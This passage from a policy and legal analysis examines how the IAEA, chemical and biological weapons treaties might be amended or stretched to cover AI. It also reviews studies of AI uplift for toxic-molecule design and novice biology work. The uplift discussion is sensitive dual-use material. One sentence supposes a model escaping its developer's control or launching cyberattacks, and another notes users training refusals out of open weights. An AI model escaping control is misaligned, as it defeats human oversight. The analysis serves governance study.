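None of the three regimes restricts the use of AI in nuclear command, which consists of the people, computers and communication links through which leaders learn of an attack and order a launch. A nuclear-armed state might use AI to interpret radar and satellite warnings, and a false alarm could contribute to a war. This is an AI-enabled weapons risk because the AI would be helping someone use nuclear weapons. Blum observes that debates about AI in the nuclear field have mostly concerned command and control, with less attention to how AI might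 help someone build a bomb.

The NPT limits who may have nuclear weapons but does not regulate the warning systems of the states that already have them. The IAEA cannot inspect these systems under its safeguards, which check that nuclear activities stay peaceful. It could not give technical help with them either, because its Statute forbids assistance that furthers a military purpose.

Article III of the IAEA Statute requires the Agency to act in conformity with UN policies that further "safeguarded worldwide disarmament". This phrase governs how the Agency carries out its functions and does not add a new one, though a lawyer might cite it to argue that the Agency can cover AI. Similarly, the International Court of Justice held that the legality of nuclear war was outside the WHO's activities, even though such a war would have overwhelmed the WHO's doctors.

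Nilsson, a former head of the IAEA's nuclear security office, warns in *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework* (2025) that intruders could use AI to fake identity data and get past access controls at civilian nuclear plants. The IAEA can issue guidance on this and review a country's protection, but states remain responsible for security at their nuclear sites.

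### A data centre that trains a general model

The last case is a company that trains a large model for office work, programming and science. Its data centre contains no pathogen, toxic chemical or nuclear material. None of the treaties requires the company to report the training run, or its government to admit inspectors. The finished model might help someone make a weapon, but the general purpose criterion gives little basis for objecting beforehand, because the company has an ordinary commercial purpose.

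Nilsson mentions small modular reactors as a possible source of electricity for AI. If a country's safeguards agreement covered a reactor that powered a data center, IAEA inspectors could account for the reactor's fuel, but they would have no right to find out what the data center's chips were computing.

A lawyer could argue that the IAEA Statute already allows safeguards on agreements about AI. Article III allows safeguards, at the parties' request, on "any bilateral or multilateral arrangement", and only the clause on requests by a single state mentions atomic energy. Two governments that had agreed to limit AI training could ask the IAEA to check their compliance on that basis. The Statute also lets the Board add "other material" to its definition of source material, and someone might propose adding computer chips.

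Neither argument is likely to succeed. In the WHO case, the Court read the treaty's words in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose, and considered the organisation's practice. The IAEA's stated purpose is to promote peaceful atomic energy, its inspectors' powers under Article XII concern nuclear projects, and the definition of source material otherwise covers only uranium and thorium. Members could amend the Statute, or perhaps record a shared understanding of it, but its present text gives the Agency no general authority over AI.

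A model that escaped its developer's control or carried out cyberattacks on its own would also be outside all three regimes, however much damage it did, unless it turned to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If the IAEA's members disagreed about this, the Board or the General Conference could ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion, with the UN General Assembly's authorisation. But Article XVII requires the question to arise "within the scope of the Agency's activities", which is essentially the condition that the WHO failed to meet.

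## How each treaty is amended, and how often that has worked

None of the three treaties gives anyone power over AI training, so governments that want an existing body to have this power could try to amend its treaty. States must accept, or ratify, an amendment under the treaty's own procedure. Usually, a country's parliament approves the change and its government then files a document with the depositary, which keeps the treaty's official records. The IAEA's members have amended their Statute three times, but states have not yet amended the articles of the Chemical Weapons Convention or the BWC.

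### The IAEA Statute

Under Article XVIII of the IAEA Statute, as reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, any member may propose an amendment. The Director General sends the text to all members at least 90 days before the General Conference considers it, and the Board of Governors submits its comments. The Conference can then approve the amendment by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Abstentions do not count as votes, so a proposal can pass even if many members abstain.

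After that, two thirds of all members, counting those that abstained or stayed away, must accept the amendment through their own constitutional processes. The amendment then comes into force for every member, even one that voted against it. A member unwilling to accept the change may leave the Agency by written notice, but still owes its contribution to that year's budget.

The IAEA dates the three successful amendments to 1963, 1973 and 1989. All three changed the make-up of the Board. Members have never used Article XVIII to add to the Agency's functions or to give its inspectors something new to inspect.

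### The Board amendment of 1999

On 1 October 1999 the General Conference approved another amendment, which would enlarge the Board from 35 members to 43. It is still not in force. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) records 68 acceptances by 12 June 2025, when 120 were needed. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* adds Niger, in December 2025, and Senegal, in April 2026, for a total of 70. The Agency had 181 members in December 2025, so the amendment now needs at least 121 acceptances.

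Seventy acceptances in about 26.5 years is an average of 2.64 a year. If that average held, the remaining 51 would take

(121 − 70) ÷ 2.64 ≈ 19 years,

and the amendment would come into force in about 2045.

This date is a poor forecast because the pace has changed. Of the 70 governments that have accepted the amendment, 41 did so by the end of 2004, and the other 29 acceptances were spread over more than 21 years. At the slower rate of about 1.4 a year, the amendment would not have enough acceptances until the 2060s. No government accepted it in 2015, 2016 or 2017, but eight have done so since the start of 2022, and at that rate it would have enough in the early 2050s. The number of acceptances required also rises by two for every three new members.

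The governments most in favour of the Board amendment probably accepted it early, and many of the rest may have no wish to accept it. The United States, China, Russia and India are not among the 70 that have accepted. Neither are Australia and Ecuador, although both have accepted a separate change to the Statute's article on finance, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article XIV, paragraph A, of the Statute*. Both governments completed the domestic procedures for that change, so a crowded parliamentary timetable does not fully explain why they have not accepted the Board amendment. A bargain between the large powers, however, could bring in dozens of acceptances within a few years, which an average of past rates would not predict.

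The delay has continued despite repeated reminders. By 2023 the General Conference had adopted twelve decisions on the subject, including the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2023), which again encouraged the remaining members to accept. The Agency has also raised the matter in bilateral meetings, offered governments help with legislation and produced a leaflet, in which it describes acceptance by two thirds of members as only "a first step". Members must also agree on a list that assigns each of them to a region, including the twelve without a regional group.

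### Ukraine's proposals of 2026

In February 2026 Ukraine tried to use the same procedure for a more contentious purpose. Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha told his diplomats in Vienna to submit amendments to the Statute and circulate them to the members. He was responding to Russia's attacks on Ukraine's energy system, which the IAEA's Director General had called a direct danger to nuclear safety. According to Ukrinform's *Ukraine initiates amendments to IAEA Statute*, Sybiha wanted "a clear mechanism of disqualification from IAEA decision-making" for a state that deliberately undermines the safe use of nuclear energy.

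Sybiha said the Statute provides no response in such cases. Article XIX does let the General Conference suspend a member's rights by a two-thirds vote, but only if the Board recommends it and the member has persistently violated the Statute or an agreement made under it. An attack on another country's electricity grid fits that wording poorly, so Ukraine had a reason to ask for new text.

There is no public sign that the General Conference acted on the proposals when it met in September. It adopted a resolution on nuclear safety in Ukraine with 63 votes, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Sybiha*. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Ukraine (2025) reported that a similar resolution passed a year earlier by 62 votes to 7, with 46 abstentions. An amendment with that support, about 90 per cent of the 69 votes cast, would easily pass the Conference. But if only those 62 governments ratified it,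 it would have about half the acceptances it needed.

More governments may also support a resolution than would support changing the rules. Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, said in February that even Ukraine's Western partners had not backed a separate Ukrainian demand to remove Russia from the Board, Sibnet reported. His account should be treated with caution because he represents a party to the dispute. But many governments would have reason to hesitate over a disqualification rule that others could later use against them.

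### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out one procedure for amendments and a faster one for technical changes to the annexes. Any State Party may propose an amendment by sending the text to the Director-General, who circulates it. If at least a third of the States Parties (65 of the 193) say within 30 days that they support considering it further, the parties hold an Amendment Conference, no sooner than 60 days after the text was circulated.

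At that conference, a majority of all States Parties, at least 97, must vote in favour, and none may vote against. A state that dislikes the proposal but does not want to block it can abstain or stay away. If the proposal passes, the amendment enters into force 30 days after the last of the states that voted for it has ratified it. It then binds all States Parties, including those that abstained.

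Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, every state that votes for an amendment must ratify it before it takes effect, so each additional vote in favour adds another parliament that can hold it up. An amendment passed with 97 votes would need 97 ratifications, and one passed with 150 would need 150. A government could vote yes in good faith, then lose an election to a successor that never ratifies. At the IAEA, one reluctant parliament makes little difference because acceptance by any two thirds of the members is enough.

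The States Parties have never held an Amendment Conference. They have instead changed what the OPCW does by ordinary decisions, as in June 2018, when they gave it the task of naming those responsible for chemical attacks. The vote was 82 to 24, according to al-bab's *Ban on chemical weapons is reinforced by today's crucial vote* (2018). Any one of the 24 countries that voted against the proposal could have stopped it if it had been an amendment.

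### Technical changes and the Novichok agents

The faster procedure applies to the annexes, which contain the Schedules and the detailed inspection rules. States can use it only for purely administrative or technical changes, except that they always use it to change the Schedules. They cannot use it for the part of the Verification Annex on challenge inspections, so nobody can weaken or extend those inspections by calling a change technical.

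Any State Party may propose a technical change. The Director-General has 60 days to assess its consequences, and the Executive Council has 90 days from receipt of the proposal to recommend that the parties adopt or reject it. If the Council recommends adoption and no State Party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. An objection sends the proposal to the Conference of the States Parties, which can decide by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach consensus, so one state can delay a technical change but cannot veto it. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the parties.

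If the Council and the parties use all the time they have and nobody objects, the procedure takes about a year:

90 + 90 + 180 = 360 days.

The first change to the Schedules followed the attack on Sergei Skripal in March 2018. That October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok-type agents, and Russia followed with its own list. In November 2019 the Conference adopted entries from both proposals by consensus. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal and 27 months after the attack.

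Some of the new entries describe a family of chemicals by its structure, so a new molecule designed with AI is already on the Schedules if it fits the description. A molecule with a different structure would need its own proposal, and a computer model can generate thousands of candidates in the time diplomats take to consider one. The ban would still cover such a molecule before it was listed, as it did Novichok, but routine declarations and inspections would not.

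The 2019 decision is the best evidence that states can update one of these treaties during an open dispute. Britain and its allies blamed Russia for the attack and Russia denied it, yet both sides accepted the new entries. But the parties were adding chemicals to an existing list under a ban they had all accepted years before, and none of them had to let inspectors into a new industry.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

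Under Article XI of the BWC, any State Party may propose an amendment. Once a majority of the States Parties (about 95 of close to 190) have accepted the amendment, it enters into force for those states. It enters into force for each remaining state on the day that state accepts it.

The article does not require a conference, a vote or a period for comments. No state can veto an amendment, but an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so some States Parties would have different obligations from others for a time, and possibly forever.

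Iran made the best-known attempt to amend the Convention at the Fourth Review Conference in 1996. Article I, in the copy published by the Acronym Institute, does not list the use of biological weapons among the acts it forbids. The drafters had relied on the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which already banned their use in war, although many governments had joined it while reserving the right to retaliate in kind. Iran proposed adding "use" to both the title and Article I. The proposal went to the depositary governments for circulation to all States Parties, according to *Agenda Item 10 Articles I-II*, a record of the discussion published by the Federation of American Scientists.

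Delegations disagreed about whether the treaty needed the word "use". According to FAS, some thought that the bans on developing and stockpiling the weapons already banned their use in practice, since nobody can use a weapon without first having it. Others wanted an explicit ban to prevent confusion. The first group could also have argued from Article XI, whether or not they did, that if only 95 states accepted the new word, a government outside that group could claim that the treaty still did not forbid it to use biological weapons.

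The conference did not adopt Iran's amendment. According to the United Nations' *Fourth Review Conference on Biological Weapons Convention Concludes* (1996), the Final Declaration took note of the proposal and recommended that States Parties consider it. The Declaration also reaffirmed that the parties understood the Convention to prohibit the use of biological weapons. This reaffirmation gave Iran most of the substance of its proposal, applied to all the parties at once and needed no ratification. The text of Article I has not changed since.

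### The procedures compared

| | IAEA Statute: amendment | Chemical Weapons Convention: amendment | Chemical Weapons Convention: technical change | BWC: amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may propose | Any member | Any State Party, but a third must support holding a conference | Any State Party | Any State Party |
| Vote | Two thirds of members present and voting | Majority of all States Parties, with no vote against | None if the Council recommends adoption and nobody objects; otherwise the Conference decides | None required by the text |
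| Ratifications needed | Two thirds of all members, or 121 of 181 | Every state that voted in favour, so at least 97 | None | Majority of States Parties, or about 95 |
| Who is bound | All members, though they may withdraw | All States Parties | All States Parties | Only states that accept |
| Record | Three in force; the Board amendment has waited since 1999 | None | First change to the Schedules adopted in 2019 | None; Iran's 1996 proposal not adopted |

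### One amendment under three procedures

Suppose a group of governments drafts an amendment that requires states to declare every AI training run above 10²⁵ operations on their territory and to admit international inspectors to the data centre. The 100-day training run in the earlier example would use almost nine times that many operations. The United States opposes the amendment, in line with its September 2026 rejection of any global regulatory body for AI, and China has not decided.

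At the IAEA, the supporters could win the first vote without either country. An amendment needs two thirds of the votes, not counting abstentions, so it would pass if 70 members voted yes and 20 voted no. Recent disagreement among members would not help them. The General Conference of September 2026 failed to agree on any of its five customary resolutions, on subjects such as safeguards and nuclear safety, according to a statement by Russia's mission that RIA Novosti reported. Life.ru adds that this was the second such failure in a row and that the European Union's closing statement acknowledged it. However, members normally adopt those resolutions by consensus, which is harder to reach than a two-thirds majority.

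The AI amendment would be much more likely to stall at ratification. At the Board amendment's average pace, 121 acceptances would take about 46 years. Even at the faster pace of its first five years, they would take more than 15. Governments might ratify faster if they were frightened of AI, but the AI amendment would expose their companies to inspection. Most governments have still not accepted the Board amendment, which required almost nothing of them and offered many of them a better chance of a seat on the Board.

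If the amendment did come into force, it would bind every member, including the United States, unless the United States left the Agency. Other members would take a threat to leave seriously because the United States is the largest contributor to the budget, and its departure would hurt nuclear inspections too. Supporters could reduce this risk by writing an amendment that allowed the IAEA to inspect AI training only when a state asked, an arrangement similar to the Agency's present safeguards agreements. The countries with the largest data centres could then remain members and not request inspections.

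At the OPCW, the same amendment would probably fail earlier. Its supporters might find 65 states willing to hold an Amendment Conference, but a single American vote against would defeat it. If the United States abstained, any other State Party could still block it, even one with little interest in AI that wanted a concession on something else. Limiting the amendment to models that design toxic chemicals would make it easier to defend as part of the OPCW's work, but one vote against would still defeat it.

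The supporters could not avoid this by calling their proposal a technical change. The Schedules list chemicals, so a training run could not be added to them. A new duty to open data centres to inspection would also be hard to describe as purely administrative or technical, and the Executive Council would have to consider this before making its recommendation.

Even if supporters could get an amendment through the conference, they would have to choose which states to persuade to vote yes. A yes vote from China would show that a leading AI power approved, but the amendment could then not enter into force anywhere until China ratified it. If China abstained, the result would look weaker, but the amendment would bind China once all the states that voted yes had ratified it.

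Amending the BWC requires no vote that the United States could block, so supporters could start collecting acceptances as soon as they had circulated their text. The text would have to create an inspectorate, because the BWC has none. If 100 states accepted the amendment, it would enter into force for them, and they would have to declare their large training runs. It would not bind the United States, or China if it also stayed out, so the inspectors could not enter the data centres where companies train most of the leading models.

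## How the regimes have grown without amendment

Amendments to these treaties rarely succeed, yet all three regimes do more than their founding texts state. Governments have signed extra agreements with the inspectors, given an organisation's staff new tasks, settled disputes by majority vote, and recorded a shared interpretation of an existing article. These methods could bring more AI-enabled weapons work under the regimes. A right to inspect AI companies is much harder to create this way, because a state must first agree to open private premises on its territory.

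### The Additional Protocol

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had also run a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, with some of the work in buildings near the reactors they had been visiting. Safeguards at the time concentrated on declared material, and inspectors had no routine right to look around the rest of the site.

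In 1995 the IAEA Board of Governors accepted that inspectors could use some new methods under existing safeguards agreements, without new consent from states. For example, inspectors could wipe surfaces for traces of enriched uranium in places they could already enter. Wider access required each state's agreement, so in May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that a state may sign in addition to its safeguards agreement.

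According to NTI (2021), a state with an Additional Protocol gives the IAEA information about and access to every part of its nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste sites. Inspectors can also enter buildings on a nuclear site at short notice. The state must report factories that make certain equipment, such as centrifuge parts, and some research that involves no nuclear material.

The duty to report research could cover some AI-enabled weapons work. If a government used an AI model to develop a better enrichment centrifuge, it would probably have to declare the project. But the Protocol leaves out purely theoretical research, and it does not cover warhead design, which is not part of the fuel cycle.

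Guinea and Somalia have brought Additional Protocols into force since mid-2025, raising the total from 144 to 146, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The 1999 Board amendment has less than half as many acceptances. One reason is that each state's Protocol takes effect separately. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* shows that Australia's was in force by December 1997, seven months after the Board approved the model.

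Several countries with significant nuclear activities or a disputed nuclear past have stayed out of the Additional Protocol. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria were missing from the IAEA's list at the end of 2024, and the European Union (2026) was still urging Syria to conclude a Protocol. Iran signed one in 2003 and applied it provisionally from January 2016 until February 2021, but never brought it into force.

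These absences matter because, without a Protocol, the Agency cannot give credible assurance that a country has no hidden nuclear activities. Even with a Protocol, the evaluation is slow. In its report on 2025, the Agency concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states was in peaceful use. It was still evaluating another 63 states that had both full safeguards and a Protocol.

Governments could copy this method for AI by having the Board approve a model agreement on data centres, which each state would sign when it was ready. However, the Additional Protocol gave inspectors better means of doing a job that the Statute and the NPT had already assigned to them. Checking AI training would be a different job, and the Statute gives no general authority for it.

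The countries with the leading AI companies could also refuse to sign, or sign on their own terms. The United States signed its Additional Protocol in June 1998, but the protocol took effect only in January 2009, after Congress passed a law on inspectors' access to private sites. The protocol lets the American government exclude activities on national security grounds. A similar exemption in an AI agreement would probably cover the most capable models.

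### Nuclear security after 2001

The IAEA Statute does not give the Agency the job of protecting its members' nuclear material from terrorists. The Agency had published advice on guarding such material since the 1970s, but this was a small part of its work until the attacks of 11 September 2001. Later that month the General Conference asked the Director General to review what the Agency could do about nuclear terrorism, and in March 2002 the Board approved a plan of action without any change to the Statute.

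The IAEA now writes security guidance, trains guards and customs officers, keeps a database of lost and stolen material, and sends experts to review a plant's security when a government asks. Most of the money for this work comes from the Nuclear Security Fund, to which governments contribute voluntarily. Voluntary funding made the work easier for members to accept, because no member had to pay for it. It also leaves the work dependent on a small group of donors, who can attach conditions or stop giving.

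The Agency could address some AI-enabled weapons risks in the same way. Donors might pay for guidance on preventing break-ins planned with AI, or for missions that test whether a plant's access controls can detect faked identities. The OPCW could offer similar advice to chemical plants. Both bodies would need only a decision by their members and some money, because the work would clearly serve their existing purposes.

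AI companies might welcome this kind of advice on protecting their weights from thieves, but the IAEA would struggle to justify giving it to a company with no connection to nuclear energy, even under the doctrine of implied powers. Security reviews also require an invitation, so an AI company with something to hide could choose not to invite the experts. Even when a plant does invite them, they cannot compel it to follow their advice.

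### The OPCW's vote on attribution

OPCW investigators in Syria at first reported only whether someone had used chemical weapons, not who. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint OPCW-UN team to name those responsible. Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate in November 2017. Britain and other governments then called a special session of the Conference of the States Parties, which gave that task to the OPCW's own staff on 27 June 2018.

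The Conference could not reach consensus, so the decision needed two thirds of the votes cast. It passed by 82 to 24, with 11 more votes than it needed.

Russia argued that the Convention allows the OPCW to establish whether an attack took place but not to assign blame. It held that only the Security Council could do that, and that giving the OPCW a new function required an amendment. Supporters of the decision replied that the Convention directs the Conference to promote the treaty's object and purpose. They could also point to the Verification Annex, which requires investigators to report anything they find that might identify the origin of a weapon. This argument is strong because evidence of a weapon's origin often shows who used it. Russia could fairly answer that the drafters described these investigations in detail without saying that the OPCW should name the attacker.

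The majority prevailed in practice. In November 2018 the Conference voted 99 to 27 for a budget that funded the new team. The team's first report, in April 2020, found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks in March 2017. A year later the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights.

A two-thirds majority could use the same power against AI-enabled chemical weapons. It could ask the attribution team to find out whether attackers had used AI to design their agent, or ask the OPCW's staff to report regularly on AI chemistry models. Neither the United States nor Russia could veto such a decision.

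But the 2018 decision gave investigators a mandate without a right of entry. The Syrian government refused to cooperate, so the team relied on samples, interviews, satellite images and other evidence it could obtain elsewhere. Investigators who wanted to know how someone had used an AI model would often need records from the servers of the company running it. The Conference could ask a government to obtain those records, but it could hardly create a right to search the company by vote, because the Convention limits where inspectors may go.

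### What the BWC's members have put on record

The BWC has no organisation that could take on a new task, so its members have relied more on recorded understandings. These are statements about what the treaty means, usually made in the final declaration of a review conference. In 1996, for example, members reaffirmed that the Convention prohibits the use of biological weapons.

Other understandings concern new science. In 1986 the Second Review Conference stated that Article I applied to advances in microbiology, genetic engineering and biotechnology. In 2006 the Sixth Review Conference broadened the wording to include developments in other fields of science relevant to the Convention. An AI model that helps someone design a pathogen easily fits that wording, even though nobody wrote it with such models in mind.

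Under the general law of treaties, lawyers interpreting a treaty must take account of any later agreement among the parties on what it means. A recorded understanding can therefore settle a doubt, such as whether "develop" includes work done entirely on a computer, but it cannot add a duty that has no basis in the text, such as admitting inspectors.

The Second Review Conference also began the BWC's confidence-building measures, through which governments exchange information about activities that might otherwise look suspicious. At the time, the United States believed that a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk had come from a military laboratory. The conference agreed that states would report on high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks, promote contacts between scientists, and encourage them to publish their work. In 1991 the Third Review Conference added other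 subjects, including vaccine factories, national laws, research on defence against biological weapons and past weapons programmes.

Submitting the reports is a political commitment, not a legal duty. For decades, fewer than half of the States Parties sent one in a typical year. The Soviet Union took part in the early exchanges while continuing its secret programme.

A review conference could add a form on AI without changing the treaty. On the form, each government might list the AI models its biodefence laboratories use, or the rules it applies to companies that develop models for biology. The answers would help governments that want to reassure each other, but they would not expose a government that lied. They would include information about a company only if its government decided to collect it.

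### What a review conference can do, and who can stop it

A review conference can assess how a treaty is working, record understandings, recommend action and organise meetings for the following years, but it cannot change the text. The parties to the BWC and the NPT adopt their final documents by consensus, so one delegation can prevent agreement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a review conference is a special session of the Conference of the States Parties and could legally vote, but in practice delegations have sought consensus there as well.

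At the BWC's Ninth Review Conference in 2022, Russia wanted the final declaration to reflect its complaint about alleged US military biological work in Ukraine. Delegates could not agree on an article-by-article review, so they recorded no new understanding of Article I, but they did set up a working group to strengthen the Convention. The chemical weapons review conference in May 2023 ended without an agreed final document, chiefly because of disputes with Russia and Syria over Syria's use of chemical weapons.

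The NPT's members have not adopted a final document since 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States blocked consensus in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and that Russia objected in 2022 to wording about the Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupies. The main dispute in May 2026 was over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on naming Iran, which Iran would not accept. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided on 22 May not to put the text forward.

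Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional issues, because a single regional issue caused each of the last three deadlocks. This would be hard while members are fighting wars over those issues, but he is right about the harm to the conferences. In 2026, they could not agree on even a minor decision. The United States proposed separately adopting the paragraphs on improving future review conferences, and Japan agreed, but Russia and China objected, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

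A failed review conference causes delay but does not weaken anyone's legal obligations, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out afterwards. The OPCW's members can still take decisions at their annual conference, and the BWC's members also meet every year, but the NPT's next review conference is not until 2031.

### The AI text of 2026

Viet's first draft, which he circulated on 6 May, called for humans to keep effective control over nuclear weapons at all times. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) reports that many states supported this wording and that some said the draft did too little about AI in nuclear command. A later version kept the call for human control and asked for measures to reduce the risks from AI.

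Viet's next revision, on 21 May, replaced both with a brief reference to discussing the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies, according to *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026). *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that Russia had called the reference to human control unnecessary. Supporters of that reference had included Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland, South Korea and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries.

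The AI text disappeared a day before the conference failed, so the dispute over Iran does not explain its loss. Even if every delegation had accepted the last draft, it would have contained no commitment on AI. Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip for later negotiations. That is possible, but they identify only Russia as objecting, so the evidence for a shared strategy is weak.

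Even the strongest wording would have addressed only the AI-enabled weapons risk in nuclear command. It was a request that nuclear-armed states keep their own weapons under human control, and it would have given the IAEA nothing to inspect in command centres or at AI companies.

The BWC's members will have a chance in 2027 to adopt a sentence confirming that Article I covers biological agents designed with AI. It would probably meet less resistance than the NPT text did, because it would restate a ban that all the parties have accepted and would not affect anyone's nuclear forces. But any member could still hold up the whole declaration over an unrelated issue, as Russia did in 2022.

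## How much AI helps someone make these weapons

Whether the weapons treaties need to change because of AI depends partly on uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to complete a harmful task with AI than without it. A chatbot that explains how nerve agents affect the body gives little uplift to someone who could read the same thing in a pharmacology textbook.

To measure uplift, researchers give one group AI and another only the ordinary internet, then compare the results. If 20 per cent succeed with AI and 10 per cent without it, the ratio of the success rates is 2. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they set harmless tasks that need some of the same knowledge and skills. Many of these tests take place entirely on a computer and cover upstream design, which means choosing or inventing an agent and planning how to make it, before anyone handles any material.

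### Molecules that a model predicts to be toxic

The best-known warning about AI and chemical weapons comes from *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022), which describes how Collaborations Pharmaceuticals generated 40,000 molecules. The company's software normally proposes possible medicines and uses data from animal tests to avoid harmful ones. The researchers reversed this so that the software looked for toxic molecules instead.

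According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the run took less than six hours on a 2015 Mac and used openly available data. The results included VX, other known chemical weapons and many substances that appeared to be new. The software predicted that many of them would kill animals at a lower dose than VX does.

Such predictions are estimated from chemicals that scientists have already tested, and they are less reliable for molecules unlike those chemicals. The company made none of the new molecules. A weapon maker would still have to find a way to produce one, obtain the precursors, survive the work, make enough of it, keep it stable and spread it. Existing nerve agents are already lethal enough for any attacker, so a longer list of possible agents does little for someone who cannot make the existing ones. The list is more useful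 to a skilled chemist, probably one working for a government, who wants an agent that is not on the Schedules.

AI can now help with some of the later steps too. The OPCW's expert group found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI tools were speeding up the search for ways to make a chemical and for the best reaction conditions. The group warned that misuse of these tools could reduce the expertise and time needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. This warning is a judgement about what could happen, and public evidence on how much AI helps people in practice comes mostly from biology.

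### Biology on a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind a chatbot.) Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions, and 47 with scientific backgrounds worked on longer problems that involved programming. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

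Novices who could use several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with AI also outscored experts working without it on three of the four sets of questions for which the researchers had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the result does not mean that AI had turned the novices into experts.

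The models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them did, so the novices must sometimes have ignored a good answer or failed to ask for one. A more skilled user might have gained more. Despite the safeguards, about 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting information that could also help someone cause harm.

### Biology in a laboratory

Someone who gets correct answers from AI may still be unable to do the laboratory work needed to grow a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested 153 novices in a Massachusetts laboratory over 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

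The participants worked without guidance on five tasks that used a harmless virus and resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of the tasks made up the core workflow: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance.

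The AI group did better on some parts of the work. About 69 per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. To use this wider evidence, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled the results of all the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI being a slight hindrance to AI more than doubling the chance of success.

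The researchers planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent of participants would complete the core sequence without AI and 40 per cent with it. So few did in either group that the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds as a statistically significant result. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the AI of that time, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

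The novices in both studies had access to similar models, so better models do not explain why AI helped so much more with answering questions on a screen than with laboratory work. One figure measures correct answers, while the other measures finished laboratory work. In the laboratory, participants needed steady hands and a sense of what healthy cells look like. Both groups there rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models also often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials, and a novice may not notice such a mistake until an experiment fails.

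Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to combine the separate tasks into one project, so a novice trying to make a weapon would face a harder job. But the participants could not study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, and a determined group could do both.

The age of the models is a more serious limit. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, and received GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended. Newer models may make fewer of the errors that held people back, and some biology tools already connect a model to specialised data. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Earlier laboratory studies had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks, and no comparable public trial has used the models of 2026.

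The newest trial does not fill this gap. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a planning exercise for novices, with no laboratory work. The company compared two models and concluded that neither gave novices material uplift in biology, but acknowledged that the sample was small and affected by one unusual result. In the company's own tests, Beam refused or redirected about 89 per cent of harmful requests, but Reflection AI has published the model's weights, so users can try to train that behaviour out.

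### Viruses that AI helped to design

All these trials test whether AI can help a beginner do something specialists already know how to do. The viruses that Ambassador Meyer mentioned to the BWC's members in August 2026 raise the possibility that AI could also help specialists make something new. CBW Events records his warning that a gap may open between what the technology can do and governments' ability to understand and control it.

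The best-known work of this kind came in September 2025 from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. Scientists there used AI models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. Doctors hope to use such viruses to treat infections that resist antibiotics.

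The experiment shows that a model can propose a whole genome that works. This is a stronger result than a prediction of toxicity because the scientists built the viruses and watched them grow. It is much weaker evidence that AI could help someone make a weapon. Bacteriophages have very small genomes, the team started from a well-studied example, and about 95 per cent of the designs failed. Viruses that infect people are harder to design, and nobody can safely test hundreds of candidates for how well they spread between humans. The scientists were also experts with a good laboratory, so a novice with the same models could not have repeated their work.

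### What the developers conclude

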